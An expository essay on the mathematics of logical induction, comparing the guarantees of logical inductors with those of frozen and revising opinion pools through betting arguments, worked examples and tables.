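# Guarantees that logical inductors have and fixed opinion pools lack

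## Opinion pools and logical inductors

An opinion pool is a rule that combines several experts' probabilities into one. If one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 90% and another at 50%, the pool returns a single number, usually some kind of average weighted by how much trust each forecaster deserves. Statisticians have studied such rules since the 1960s.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced logical inductors in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal mathematical language and revises those probabilities day by day, while a slow prover works through the theorems. It is defined by the condition that no betting strategy a computer can work out quickly can win without limit against these probabilities while risking only a bounded sum. From this condition alone, they proved many guarantees about how the probabilities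 behave over time.

Opinion pools and logical inductors both assign one probability to each sentence, and both can draw on many sources to do it. This raises the question of whether a pool with a fixed list of experts and fixed weights could have the same guarantees as an inductor and, where it can't, what it lacks.

### Uncertainty about logic

Someone who has never computed the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" a probability of 10%, since there are ten digits and no obvious reason to favour one. They can improve on that estimate by calculating, but not by observing the outside world.

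Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with a computer whose output nobody has seen yet. The output might depend on an input set by a hidden coin toss, or it might come from a program, not yet run, that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, applies to uncertainty about the coin but doesn't help with the digit.

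Ordinary probability theory rules out the 10%. Let $\phi$ be the sentence. If $\phi$ is true, then "1+1=2 implies $\phi$" is also true. Under the laws of probability, whenever $A$ implies $B$, the probability of $B$ is at least that of $A$, so anyone who is certain that 1+1=2 must be certain of $\phi$. If $\phi$ is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that $\phi$ must have probability 0. The probability must therefore be 1 or 0, and choosing between them requires the calculation that nobody has done. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950. One family of repairs suspends the inequality until somebody has proved the implication, but this doesn't answer the original question of which probability to use before there is a proof.

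Such numbers are needed for more than digits of π. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a program that must deal with an unfamiliar program whose code it can read. The first program may need a degree of confidence about what the other will do well before it has a proof either way.

The standard theory of pooling rules out this difficulty by assumption. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define an event as a set of possible worlds. If these are the logically possible worlds, the sentence about π holds in all of them or in none, so every expert already gives it 1 or 0 and there is nothing left to pool. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, likewise assume for most of their book that the experts' probabilities obey the probability axioms. A fair comparison with logical inductors has to loosen this assumption and let experts assign numbers to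 sentences whose truth they have not yet worked out. Most of the pooling formulas can still be used after this change.

### How a pool combines opinions

Suppose there are $k$ experts, and expert $i$ gives sentence $\phi$ the probability $P_i(\phi)$. Each expert has a fixed weight $w_i$, which is zero or positive, and the weights sum to 1. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean:

$$P(\phi) = w_1P_1(\phi) + \dots + w_kP_k(\phi).$$

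Logarithmic pools multiply where the linear pool adds, and they come in two forms. The sentence-wise logarithmic pool treats each sentence separately and works with odds, the ratio of a sentence's probability to the probability of its negation. It takes the weighted geometric mean of the experts' odds and converts the result back to a probability:

$$\frac{P(\phi)}{1-P(\phi)} = \prod_{i=1}^{k}\left(\frac{P_i(\phi)}{1-P_i(\phi)}\right)^{w_i}.$$

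The joint logarithmic pool begins with complete possibilities. Each possibility $\omega$ settles every sentence under discussion, and the pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for it, then rescales so that the results sum to 1:

$$P(\omega) = \frac{\prod_{i} P_i(\omega)^{w_i}}{\sum_{\omega'}\prod_{i} P_i(\omega')^{w_i}}.$$

The probability of a sentence is then the sum of $P(\omega)$ over the possibilities in which it is true.

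Suppose two experts with equal weights give $\phi$ probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The linear pool returns $(0.9+0.5)/2 = 0.70$. The sentence-wise logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of their odds, $\sqrt{9\times 1}=3$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. The joint form also gives 0.75 if the only possibilities are "$\phi$" and "not $\phi$". The logarithmic result is higher because 0.9 is far from 0.5 on the odds scale, which gives the more confident expert more influence.

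With three possibilities the two logarithmic forms come apart. Elkin and Pettigrew give an example in which Rodrigo and Stefan disagree about how heavy the rain will be but agree that there is an even chance of none. With equal weights, the three rules return the following, to three decimal places:

| | Heavy rain | Light rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigo | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Stefan | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
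| Linear pool | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Sentence-wise logarithmic pool | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.500 |
| Joint logarithmic pool | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.515 |

The sentence-wise numbers sum to about 0.98, so they are not a probability distribution. The joint numbers sum to 1 (apart from rounding), but the joint pool gives "no rain" 0.515 when both men said 0.5. Elkin and Pettigrew trace this to how finely one divides the possibilities before multiplying, a choice that a linear pool doesn't require. Dividing them into just "$\phi$" and "not $\phi$" gives the sentence-wise form, and dividing them as finely as possible gives the joint form.

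Because the joint pool multiplies the experts' probabilities, it gives a possibility probability 0 whenever any expert with positive weight does. If every possibility gets a 0 from some such expert, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, so Dietrich and List require every expert to give each possibility a positive probability. They also assume finitely many possibilities for simplicity. Arithmetic has infinitely many sentences, so the straightforward way to use a joint pool there is to apply it to a finite batch of sentences at a time.

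The linear pool is usually named after Mervyn Stone, though Dietrich and List suggest that the idea may go back to Laplace. In *The Opinion Pool*, Stone (1961) asked when a decision based on the pooled probabilities does at least as well as the worst expert's decision. His theorems needed extra conditions even for this weak guarantee, and one of those conditions applies only to two experts. Much of the theory of logarithmic pools dates from the 1980s, when Christian Genest and several co-authors worked out which rules satisfy which requirements. Genest and Zidek (1986) surveyed the field in *Combining Probability Distributions*.

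Most arguments for one pool over another appeal to axioms, which are general requirements that a good rule should meet. Eventwise independence requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation requires the pool to leave the experts' opinion unchanged when they agree on every probability. Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 proved that, with more than two possible worlds, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both axioms.

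A practical argument for independence is that nobody can shift the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the agenda. Independence seems much harder to justify for composite events. Dietrich and List ask why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should ignore what the experts think about snow and about wind separately. The main argument for logarithmic pools is external Bayesianity, the property that pooling and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling. The joint form has this property, but so do other rules, and Dietrich and List concede that nobody has found a fully compelling set of axioms that only logarithmic pooling satisfies.

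All of these axioms relate the pool to its experts. None depends on which statements are true, and only external Bayesianity involves change over time, in the form of a single update. A pool can therefore satisfy every axiom cited in its favour and still remain confidently wrong about arithmetic forever.

### Markets, traders and logical inductors

Garrabrant and colleagues start from a test that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used to defend the laws of probability. A person's beliefs fail the test if they allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair by the person's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Assigning 10% to the digit of π fails, because a bookmaker who has computed the digit can take the winning side. Passing would require knowing every logical fact in advance. The logical induction criterion still tests beliefs with bets, but it limits what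 the bookmaker can do. Stating the criterion requires four definitions.

A *deductive process* is a computable sequence $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \dots$ of finite sets of sentences, where $D_n$ contains everything proven by day $n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the natural numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. The process is like mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a public database.

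A *plausible world* on day $n$ is an assignment $W$ of true (1) or false (0) to all sentences that obeys propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything in the database $D_n$ true. This is a much weaker condition than being possible. Until the proofs in $D_n$ settle the 87,653rd digit of π, some plausible worlds make it a 7 and others don't, which leaves room for a probability between 0 and 1. Adding "$\phi$ or $\psi$" to the database rules out every world in which both are false, even if the database never contains a proof of either one.

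A *market* is a computable sequence of daily prices $P_1, P_2, P_3, \dots$, where $P_n(\phi)$ is a fraction between 0 and 1 for every sentence $\phi$. A share in $\phi$ pays \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a new column each day. They insist on writing the numbers down because what a reasoner believes differs from what it could work out. For example, anyone can work out whether "1+1+1+…+1 is even" is true for a long row of ones, but they don't know until they count them.

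A *trader* is a strategy that each day buys or sells shares in sentences at the day's prices. For day $n$ one can write it as

$$T_n = \xi_1\,(\phi_1 - P_n(\phi_1)) + \dots + \xi_m\,(\phi_m - P_n(\phi_m)).$$

Each bracket stands for one share in a sentence minus its price that day. The coefficient $\xi_j$ is the number of shares bought, negative for a sale, and may depend on all prices up to and including day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys the cheaper of $\phi$ and "not not $\phi$" and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares equal to the price gap in dollars. If shares in $\phi$ cost 40 cents and shares in "not not $\phi$" cost 60 cents, it buys 0.2 shares of $\phi$ for 8 cents and sells 0.2 shares of "not not $\phi$" for 12 cents. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world because the two sentences always have the same truth value, so the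 trader keeps 4 cents whether or not $\phi$ is true.

The amounts must vary continuously with the prices, because otherwise there may be no prices at which buying and selling balance. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price, no price would balance the two. If the amounts change continuously, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

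The trader must also be *efficiently computable*, meaning that a computer can produce its strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. The time can grow like a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$, but not like $2^n$. The choice of polynomial time as the limit is a matter of convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit on the traders would allow inductors that run faster but learn less.

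A *logical inductor* over a deductive process is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. A trader exploits a market if the value of its holdings, over all days and plausible worlds, is bounded below but not above. A trader that wins occasionally, or even wins a large amount, does not exploit the market if its total gains are bounded.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a market exists, even though its prices must resist exploitation by infinitely many traders at once, each free to react to those prices. For any deductive process there is a computable sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion, so there is a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic and for any other theory whose axioms a program can list. The proof gives an explicit algorithm, which sets each day's prices to counter the combined trades of a growing list of traders. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues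 (2017) explain in a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that they designed logical inductors to meet only two requirements, computability and resistance to exploitation. Ten other requirements that earlier writers had proposed, including coherence in the limit and calibration, turned out to follow.

The traders in a logical inductor must run in polynomial time, but the inductor itself may have an enormous running time. Its guarantees hold in the limit, or with errors that shrink at no useful known rate. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and there is no reason to expect it to beat a panel of number theorists any time soon. A comparison with opinion pools therefore has to be about what each is certain to get right eventually.

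### Frozen pools and revising pools

In a "fixed opinion pool", the weights and the list of experts are fixed, but the term leaves open whether the experts' opinions are fixed too. The whole comparison with logical inductors depends on whether they are.

In a *frozen pool* the experts' probabilities never change. Their numbers go into the formula once, and the pool quotes the same price for a sentence on every later day, whatever the deductive process has proven in the meantime. In a *revising pool* the list and the weights stay put, but the experts may change their minds, so the linear version on day $n$ is

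$$P_n(\phi) = w_1P_{1,n}(\phi) + \dots + w_kP_{k,n}(\phi),$$

where $P_{i,n}$ is what expert $i$ thinks on that day.

No choice of experts, weights or pooling formula can make a frozen pool over arithmetic a logical inductor, provided that a program can compute the pool's prices, as the definition of a market requires. If the pool gives some theorem a price below 1, then once the theorem is in the database, a trader can buy a share every day at that same price, and every share is worth \$1. To rule out such trades, the pool would have to give every theorem exactly 1 and every refutable sentence exactly 0 from the start. A program that did so would separate the theorems of Peano arithmetic from the refutable sentences, and if the axioms are consistent, no such program exists, by a standard result that grew out of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The argument applies however good the experts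 are, so even a logical inductor's prices would fail if somebody copied them on day one million and used them ever after.

A revising pool can have every guarantee that a logical inductor has. If a linear pool puts all its weight on one expert, and that expert is a logical inductor, then the pool's prices are the inductor's prices and have the same guarantees. Such a rule is known in the literature on pooling as a dictatorship and is mostly regarded as a degenerate case, but it is a legitimate choice of fixed weights. The claim that revising pools never have an inductor's guarantees is therefore false, and a weaker claim is needed.

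A pool whose experts can revise their probabilities still has no guarantee of its own. This follows from unanimity preservation, one of the axioms that count in favour of pooling, which requires the pool to return the experts' shared probability when they all agree. If the experts are free to revise but all give every sentence a probability of 0.5 forever, a linear pool or a sentence-wise logarithmic pool will always give "1+1=2" a probability of 0.5, whatever the weights. If the experts are instead identical logical inductors, the same pool with the same weights is a logical inductor. The difference therefore comes entirely from the experts.

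Saying that revising pools lack a guarantee therefore means that, for any fixed weights, there are some experts whose pool does not satisfy it. One pool that does well is not a counterexample. The harder cases lie between these two extremes, where the experts learn something but not everything, or where each is reliable about different sentences and the weights cannot change to reflect this.

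## Protection against unlimited losses

A logical inductor may underprice a theorem for a long time and lose money to traders that buy shares in it, as long as no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues write the condition for exploitation as a formula. If $T_i$ stands for the trades on day $i$, then $W(T_1+\dots+T_n)$ is what the trader's holdings are worth in world $W$ after $n$ days, less the cash spent. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

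$$\{\,W(T_1+\dots+T_n) : n\ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n\,\}$$

is bounded below but not above. In other words, there is some figure, perhaps −\$500, below which the holdings never fall on any day in any world that the database still allows, and there is no such figure on the upside.

"Logical Induction" gives the example of a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day and a trader that buys one share a day. An imagined person behind the market must trade at the listed prices and pay \$1 on each share once the database contains the sentence. Suppose this happens on day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent \$49.50, and the shares are still worthless in some plausible worlds, where 1+1 is not 2. From day 100 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world. The trader's 100 shares cost \$50 and are worth \$100, and each further day adds 50 cents of profit. The trader exploits the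 market because the net value of its holdings never falls below −\$49.50 and grows without limit.

To count as an exploiter, a trader must have limited plausible losses as well as unlimited plausible gains. Suppose the theory can neither prove nor refute some sentence, and its price is 50 cents every day. A trader that buys one share a day will, after $n$ days, be up $n/2$ dollars in some plausible worlds and down $n/2$ dollars in others, and no proof ever rules out either kind of world. This trader is gambling with growing stakes, and the definition doesn't count it as an exploiter because its plausible losses have no limit.

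### The comparison with a Dutch book

The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker can make a classical Dutch book against someone by knowing just one logical fact that the other person doesn't. Eells, and Ian Hacking in 1967, called for a weaker test that a limited reasoner could pass. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this idea as the cornerstone of their framework.

In one respect, though, their test is harder to pass. A Dutch book has to win in every possible world. An exploiting trader only needs winnings that have no limit across the plausible worlds, and it may lose in most of them if its losses never exceed a fixed limit. This makes a large difference for sentences that nobody can ever prove or refute, but none for "1+1=2", because all plausible worlds agree on it once it is proved.

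### Why every frozen pool is exploitable

A frozen pool over arithmetic is exploitable because no program can separate the theorems of a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic from its refutable sentences, so the pool must misprice at least one theorem or refutable sentence. The full argument also sets a minimum size for the error. It combines known results and does not come from a published theorem about pools.

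The sets of provable and disprovable sentences are *recursively inseparable*, which means that no program can sort all sentences into two groups with every provable sentence in one and every disprovable sentence in the other. This is stronger than the more familiar claim that no program can tell theorems from non-theorems, because the program may put undecidable sentences in either group. The stronger claim is needed here because a pool may also give undecidable sentences any price.

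A pool's own prices provide a direct way to see why the separation fails. Suppose some program computes the pool's price for every sentence as an exact fraction. One can then write another program, $M$, that does the following:

1. It obtains a copy of its own source code, which a standard technique allows.
2. It forms the sentence $\phi$: "$M$ outputs 1".
3. It computes the pool's price for $\phi$.
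4. If the price is above 50 cents, it outputs 0. Otherwise it outputs 1.

$M$ always finishes, because the pool's program does. Peano arithmetic can verify any finished computation step by step, so it settles $\phi$. If the price is above 50 cents, $M$ outputs 0 and $\phi$ is refutable, so the pool charges more than 50 cents for something worthless. If the price is 50 cents or less, $M$ outputs 1 and $\phi$ is a theorem, so the pool charges 50 cents or less for something worth a dollar. Either way, the pool's price is off by at least 50 cents for a sentence that the database will eventually settle.

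This argument is the usual proof of inseparability, with the pool's prices used to sort the sentences. It works even if the prices are incoherent. Correcting the bad price by hand doesn't help, because the corrected pool is also fixed and has a bad price somewhere else.

One can write a similar program against a logical inductor's price on day 23. The price of that sentence will then be wrong that day, but the inductor can change it later. A frozen pool's price stays at the value that $M$ looked up.

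Suppose the pool prices $\phi$ at $q$, where $\phi$ is a theorem whose proof enters the database on day $t$. The trader buys one share a day. Before day $t$, it can lose at most $q(t-1)$ dollars in any plausible world. On every day $n$ from then on, its profit is $n(1-q)$ dollars in every plausible world. With a price of 40 cents and a proof on day 1,001, the trader is never down more than \$400. On day 1,001 it is up about \$600, and it gains 60 cents on each day after that. If $\phi$ is refutable and costs $r$, the trader sells one share a day instead. It can be down at most $(1-r)(t-1)$ dollars before the refutation, and afterwards it is up $rn$ dollars. The trader doesn't need to know when the proof or refutation will arrive. It places the same order every day, so it is efficiently computable, and its trades are continuous because they don't depend on the prices.

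Irrational prices need a small adjustment, because the definition of a market requires rational prices and logarithmic pools often return irrational ones. If two equally weighted experts give $\phi$ probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2, their odds are 2 and 1, the pooled odds are $\sqrt2$, and the pooled probability is $2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.586. Anyone who runs such a pool as a market has to round its prices. $M$ can also use an approximation within 1/8 of the pool's exact price, and the pool is still wrong by at least 37.5 cents. If the market publishes a closer approximation each day, the quoted prices move slightly, but the trader still gains at least 25 cents on every share once the rounding error is below 1/8.

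### Computable priors over arithmetic

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, reach a closely related result in a different way. They start with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wanted a theory of inductive reasoning whose language is rich enough to state scientific hypotheses and whose probabilities are accessible, which they interpret as computable if possible. They prove that no program can compute a probability function that assigns probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and under which the probability that one of several provably exclusive sentences is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

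The proof uses a probability function to answer every arithmetical question. It goes through a list of all sentences and accepts each one or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far above 0. At every step at least one choice works, and a program that can compute the probabilities will eventually find it. The accepted sentences form a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can produce such an extension.

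A frozen pool's computable prices over arithmetic are never coherent, so a classical Dutch book against them always exists. Inseparability also lets us identify a single bad price and put a minimum size on its error. Mercier and colleagues also rule out probabilities that a program can approach only from below or only from above.

They also show that coherent probabilities over arithmetic can be computed in the limit. A program can produce guesses that converge to each probability, but nobody can tell at any stage how close the current guess is. They consider this inadequate, writing, "For finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile." They conclude that they still don't know how to define a computable probability function that learns logically.

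A logical inductor comes close to what they are looking for. Its daily prices are computable but become fully coherent only in the limit, and the limiting prices are not computable. Their complaint about computability in the limit also applies to the inductor, because it has no useful rate of convergence either.

### Coherence is not enough

The frozen pool loses because it does not update on proofs. The experts could still be exploited if they accepted each theorem as soon as the database contained it and otherwise kept their probabilities coherent, as a simple example shows.

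The language can include an endless supply of new sentences $c_1, c_2, c_3, \dots$ about which the theory has no axioms, so the database never settles any of them. An expert who treats them as independent tosses of a fair coin has coherent probabilities, so nobody can make a Dutch book against them. A trader can still exploit this expert by buying, on each day $k$, one share of "$c_1$ to $c_k$ are all true" for $2^{-k}$ dollars. Its total spending is $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots$, which never exceeds \$1, so it can never lose more than \$1. But the world in which all the $c$'s are true stays plausible forever, and in that world the trader's $n$ shares are worth $n$ dollars on day $n$, so its possible gains have no limit.

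The expert may have done nothing wrong. By the expert's own odds, each of these trades was fair, and there is an even chance that $c_1$ is false and all the shares are worthless. No proof ever settles the $c$'s, so no share ever pays out, and the person behind the market keeps the trader's dollar.

The best reply is that the expert can't learn that the $c$'s are all true. Suppose somebody later observes them one at a time, and the first thousand all turn out to be true. The expert's conditional probability for the next one is the price of "the first 1,001 are all true" divided by the price of "the first 1,000 are all true", which is still exactly 1/2. The expert initially gave the hypothesis "they are all true" a probability of 0, and no amount of confirming evidence can raise it. Garrabrant and colleagues make the general point in their shorter paper that conditioning dogmatic beliefs on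 new sentences can cause problems that don't arise for non-dogmatic beliefs.

Now add a pattern expert, who thinks there is an even chance that something makes all the $c$'s true and who otherwise treats them as fair coins. This expert gives "the first $k$ are all true" a probability of $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot2^{-k}$, which never falls below 1/2. With equal weights, the prices are as follows:

| Number of $c$'s ($k$) | Fair-coin expert | Pattern expert | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
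|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.563 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.251 | 0.030 |
| 20 | below 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| Cost of one share for every $k$ | \$1 | unlimited | unlimited | under \$2.20 |

Because both experts spread their remaining probability evenly, the two logarithmic forms agree here if one applies the joint form to only the first $k$ sentences each time.

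The linear pool is safe from this trader because its price never drops below 25 cents. The trader's spending therefore grows without limit, and in worlds where $c_1$ is false it loses all of that money. The logarithmic pool is vulnerable because its price falls too quickly. Each additional sentence halves the fair-coin expert's odds and shrinks the pooled odds by a factor of about $\sqrt2$, which is fast enough to keep the trader's total cost finite. Reducing the fair-coin expert's weight to 1% leaves the pool vulnerable and only raises the trader's maximum loss to roughly \$100.

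The pools also differ in what they can learn. If the first ten $c$'s are true, the linear pool's prices imply a probability of 0.999 for the eleventh. The sentence-wise logarithmic pool's prices imply 0.713, and further confirmations lower this towards 0.707.

A different trader defeats the linear pool as well. Both experts give low probabilities to the pattern in which $c_1$ is false and all the others are true, and the linear pool prices the first $k$ steps of this pattern at $0.75\times2^{-k}$. A trader that buys one share in the first $k$ steps for each $k$ spends less than 75 cents in total, and the value of its holdings grows without limit if the pattern holds. Adding an expert that gives this pattern a higher probability would still leave some other pattern to exploit. Whenever a pattern can continue in two ways, coherent prices must give at least one of them no more than half the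 price of the pattern so far. Following the cheaper branch at every step therefore produces a pattern whose first $k$ steps cost at most $2^{-k}$. A trader can find this pattern if a program can compute the pool's prices. It may need many days to work out each branch, but a frozen pool's prices won't change in the meantime.

So even over a theory that contains no arithmetic, where computable coherent prices do exist, a frozen pool is exploitable. The post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* uses the same kind of branching tree to extend this conclusion to all constant prices, computable or not. The limiting prices of a logical inductor are themselves a constant distribution, so someone who obtained them and quoted them from the first day would be exploitable. An inductor's protection depends on its prices moving towards the limit over time.

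### Non-dogmatism

Logical inductors never permanently rule out a possibility unless the theory refutes it. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-dogmatism and prove two versions of it. In the version for single sentences, the limiting price of $\phi$ is above 0 if the theory does not refute $\phi$, and below 1 if the theory does not prove $\phi$.

The proof again uses a trader with \$1 to spend. It spends 50 cents on one share when the price of $\phi$ falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when the price falls below 1/4, and so on, halving its spending each time. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect infinitely many shares for its dollar. Since the theory never refutes $\phi$, there would always be a plausible world in which each of those shares was worth \$1, and the trader would exploit the market. As no efficiently computable trader exploits a logical inductor, the price can't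 go to 0. (The actual proof smooths out the sudden purchases to make the trades continuous.)

This version doesn't exclude the fair-coin expert, whose price for "the first $k$ are all true" is positive for every $k$ but shrinks towards 0 as $k$ grows. The uniform version does exclude it. For any list of sentences that a program can enumerate and that are consistent with the theory and with one another, there is a single number $\varepsilon>0$ such that the limiting price of every sentence on the list is at least $\varepsilon$. Applied to the list "the first 1 is true", "the first 2 are true" and so on, this gives the hypothesis that they are all true a limiting probability of at least $\varepsilon$.

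Garrabrant and colleagues apply the uniform version to ZFC, the standard infinite set of axioms for set theory. Someone who gave each axiom an independent even chance would have to give the whole set a probability of 0. An inductor that starts from pure logic gives the whole set a positive probability, assuming that the axioms are consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a lower bound that is higher for simpler sentences. The limiting price of any sentence that the theory does not refute is at least $C\cdot2^{-\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and $C$ is a positive constant for the given inductor. The theorem does not give a value for $C$, so the probability may be tiny.

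No computable, coherent frozen pool can be non-dogmatic in the uniform sense about the $c$'s. By always taking the lower-priced branch, a program can enumerate a consistent list whose prices in the pool go to 0. This argument doesn't apply to an inductor's limiting prices, because no program can compute them and so follow their lower-priced branches.

Revising pools can inherit non-dogmatism, and linear pools do so very easily. If one expert with weight $w$ always gives a sentence a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, a linear pool always gives it at least $w\varepsilon$. Giving a logical inductor 1% of the weight therefore makes a linear pool non-dogmatic in both senses, however dogmatic the other experts are. A logarithmic pool can become dogmatic much more easily, because if one expert's probability for a sentence tends to 0, the pool's does too, unless another expert's odds rise fast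 enough to compensate.

A fixed linear pool that includes a logical inductor doesn't inherit the inductor's protection against unlimited losses. Suppose the inductor has 1% of the weight, and the other 99% belongs to a frozen expert who prices some theorem at 50 cents. The inductor's price for the theorem will approach \$1, but the pool's price will approach only 50.5 cents, and a trader can keep buying at that price forever. One expert who gives a possibility a positive probability can keep the pool's probability above zero, but can't correct the other experts' mistakes.

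### What the guarantee leaves out

The definition of a logical inductor does not specify how much the inductor can lose. A trader with bounded risk might gain \$5 in total or \$5 trillion, and the definition sets no date by which its gains must stop.

The protection against unlimited losses restricts prices on any particular day very little. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, a logical inductor remains one if every price on the 23rd day is changed to 0. Traders can make a large profit on that day, but only a finite one. To prove the result, the researchers take a trader that exploits one market and adapt it to the other by giving it a stored copy of the first market's prices for the days that differ. The trader then places the same orders in both markets, and its total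 worth differs only by a fixed amount, which can't turn an unlimited gain into a limited one.

A finite record of prices therefore can't show whether a market is a logical inductor. A market can copy a bad frozen pool for its first million days and still be an inductor if it copies an inductor from then on. It is not an inductor if it freezes after a million days, even if it copied one until then.

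The protection also fails against traders with more computing time. The post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* considers sentences of the form "on day $n$, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader with enough time to calculate the inductor's prices can determine whether each such sentence is true. It can buy the true ones for less than 50 cents and sell the false ones for at least 50 cents, gaining at least 50 cents a share. If it waits for the database to settle each bet before making the next, it never risks more than \$1, and its gains have no limit. Polynomial-time traders can't do this in general, because they lack the time to calculate the prices in advance, and the continuity rule stops them from switching abruptly between buying and selling at 50 cents.

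Over any finite period, a frozen pool may do better than a logical inductor. A panel of mathematicians might price thousands of arithmetical sentences almost perfectly, while an inductor assigns nonsensical prices for the same number of days without violating its definition. The panel's one guaranteed mistake may concern a program like $M$, which could run for longer than anyone is willing to wait. Even a simple mistake can take a long time to produce large losses. Suppose an inductor loses \$1 million in its early days and nothing afterwards, while a frozen pool loses only 50 cents a day, to a trader that buys one share of a theorem each day. The pool's losses will overtake the inductor's after two million days, or about 5,500 years.

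## Coherent beliefs in the limit

If a market's prices keep swinging up and down, or settle on incoherent values, a trader can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. No efficiently computable trader can do this to a logical inductor, so its prices must converge to coherent probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove both convergence and coherence. Whether an opinion pool can match these results depends on its experts and on whether it adds or multiplies their probabilities.

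### Prices that settle

The convergence theorem says that for every sentence $\phi$ the limit

$$P_\infty(\phi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} P_n(\phi)$$

exists. Suppose it didn't for some sentence. Then there would be a middle price $p$ and a margin $\varepsilon$ such that the price fell below $p-\varepsilon$ on infinitely many days and rose above $p+\varepsilon$ on infinitely many others. A trader could buy a share at the low price, wait, and sell it at the high price, gaining at least $2\varepsilon$ each time. It never has to know whether $\phi$ is true, because it has sold the share again. The argument therefore covers sentences that the theory can neither prove nor refute.

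In the full proof, the trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, so it buys nothing at $p-\varepsilon/2$ and steadily increases its order as the price falls to $p-\varepsilon$. The trader also never owns more than one share, which limits its possible loss. If it bought a share every day the price was low, it might buy ten shares before the first rise, a hundred before the second and a thousand before the third. Each batch would make a profit, but the possible loss would grow without limit, so the trader would not count as an exploiter.

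A pool fails this test if one of its experts keeps oscillating. Suppose one expert alternates between assigning 0.2 and 0.8 to a sentence, another always assigns 0.5, and the two have equal weights. The linear pool then alternates between 0.35 and 0.65. A trader that buys at 35 cents and sells at 65 cents gains 30 cents per cycle and never has more than 35 cents at risk. Cutting the oscillating expert's weight to 1% reduces the gain to 0.6 cents per cycle, but the total still grows without limit. With equal weights, the sentence-wise logarithmic pool does slightly worse than the linear pool, alternating between 1/3 and 2/3.

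Experts can behave like this for good reasons. Suppose someone gives $A$ and $B$ independent even chances and then learns that $A$ implies $B$. Bayes' theorem rules out the case where $A$ is true and $B$ false, so the probability of $A$ falls to 1/3 and that of $B$ rises to 2/3. The post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows how to manipulate someone this way. Somebody who chooses which implications to prove can lower a sentence's probability by proving that it implies many things, then raise it by proving that many things imply it. Every proof is valid, and the victim updates correctly on each one. As a real-life example, the post suggests that learning that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox may reduce someone's belief in the axiom.

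A logical inductor's beliefs converge regardless of the order in which its deductive process releases proofs. A later post, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, describes a prior by Sam Eisenstat that also resists manipulation through the order of proofs and converges to a coherent distribution. Pooling opinions does not itself prevent this manipulation. Any manipulable expert with positive weight can keep a linear pool from converging unless another expert's movements cancel it out.

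If every expert's probability converges, a linear pool converges to the weighted average of their limits. A logarithmic pool usually converges too, but it may not if one expert's probability approaches 1 while another's approaches 0. Suppose one expert's odds for $\phi$ on day $n$ are $4^n$, and the other's are $4^{-n}$ on even days and $4^{-n}/16$ on odd days. The first expert's probability tends to 1 and the second's to 0. With equal weights, the pooled odds alternate between 1 and 1/4, so the pooled probability alternates between 0.5 and 0.2 forever.

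### What the limits look like

Settling is a weak requirement by itself, since a market that prices everything at 50 cents forever has also settled. The limit coherence theorem says that an inductor's limiting prices satisfy three conditions, which the logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 to be enough for a genuine probability distribution:

- if the theory proves $\phi$, then $P_\infty(\phi)=1$;
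- if the theory refutes $\phi$, then $P_\infty(\phi)=0$;
- if the theory proves that $\phi$ and $\psi$ are not both true, then $P_\infty(\phi\text{ or }\psi)=P_\infty(\phi)+P_\infty(\psi)$.

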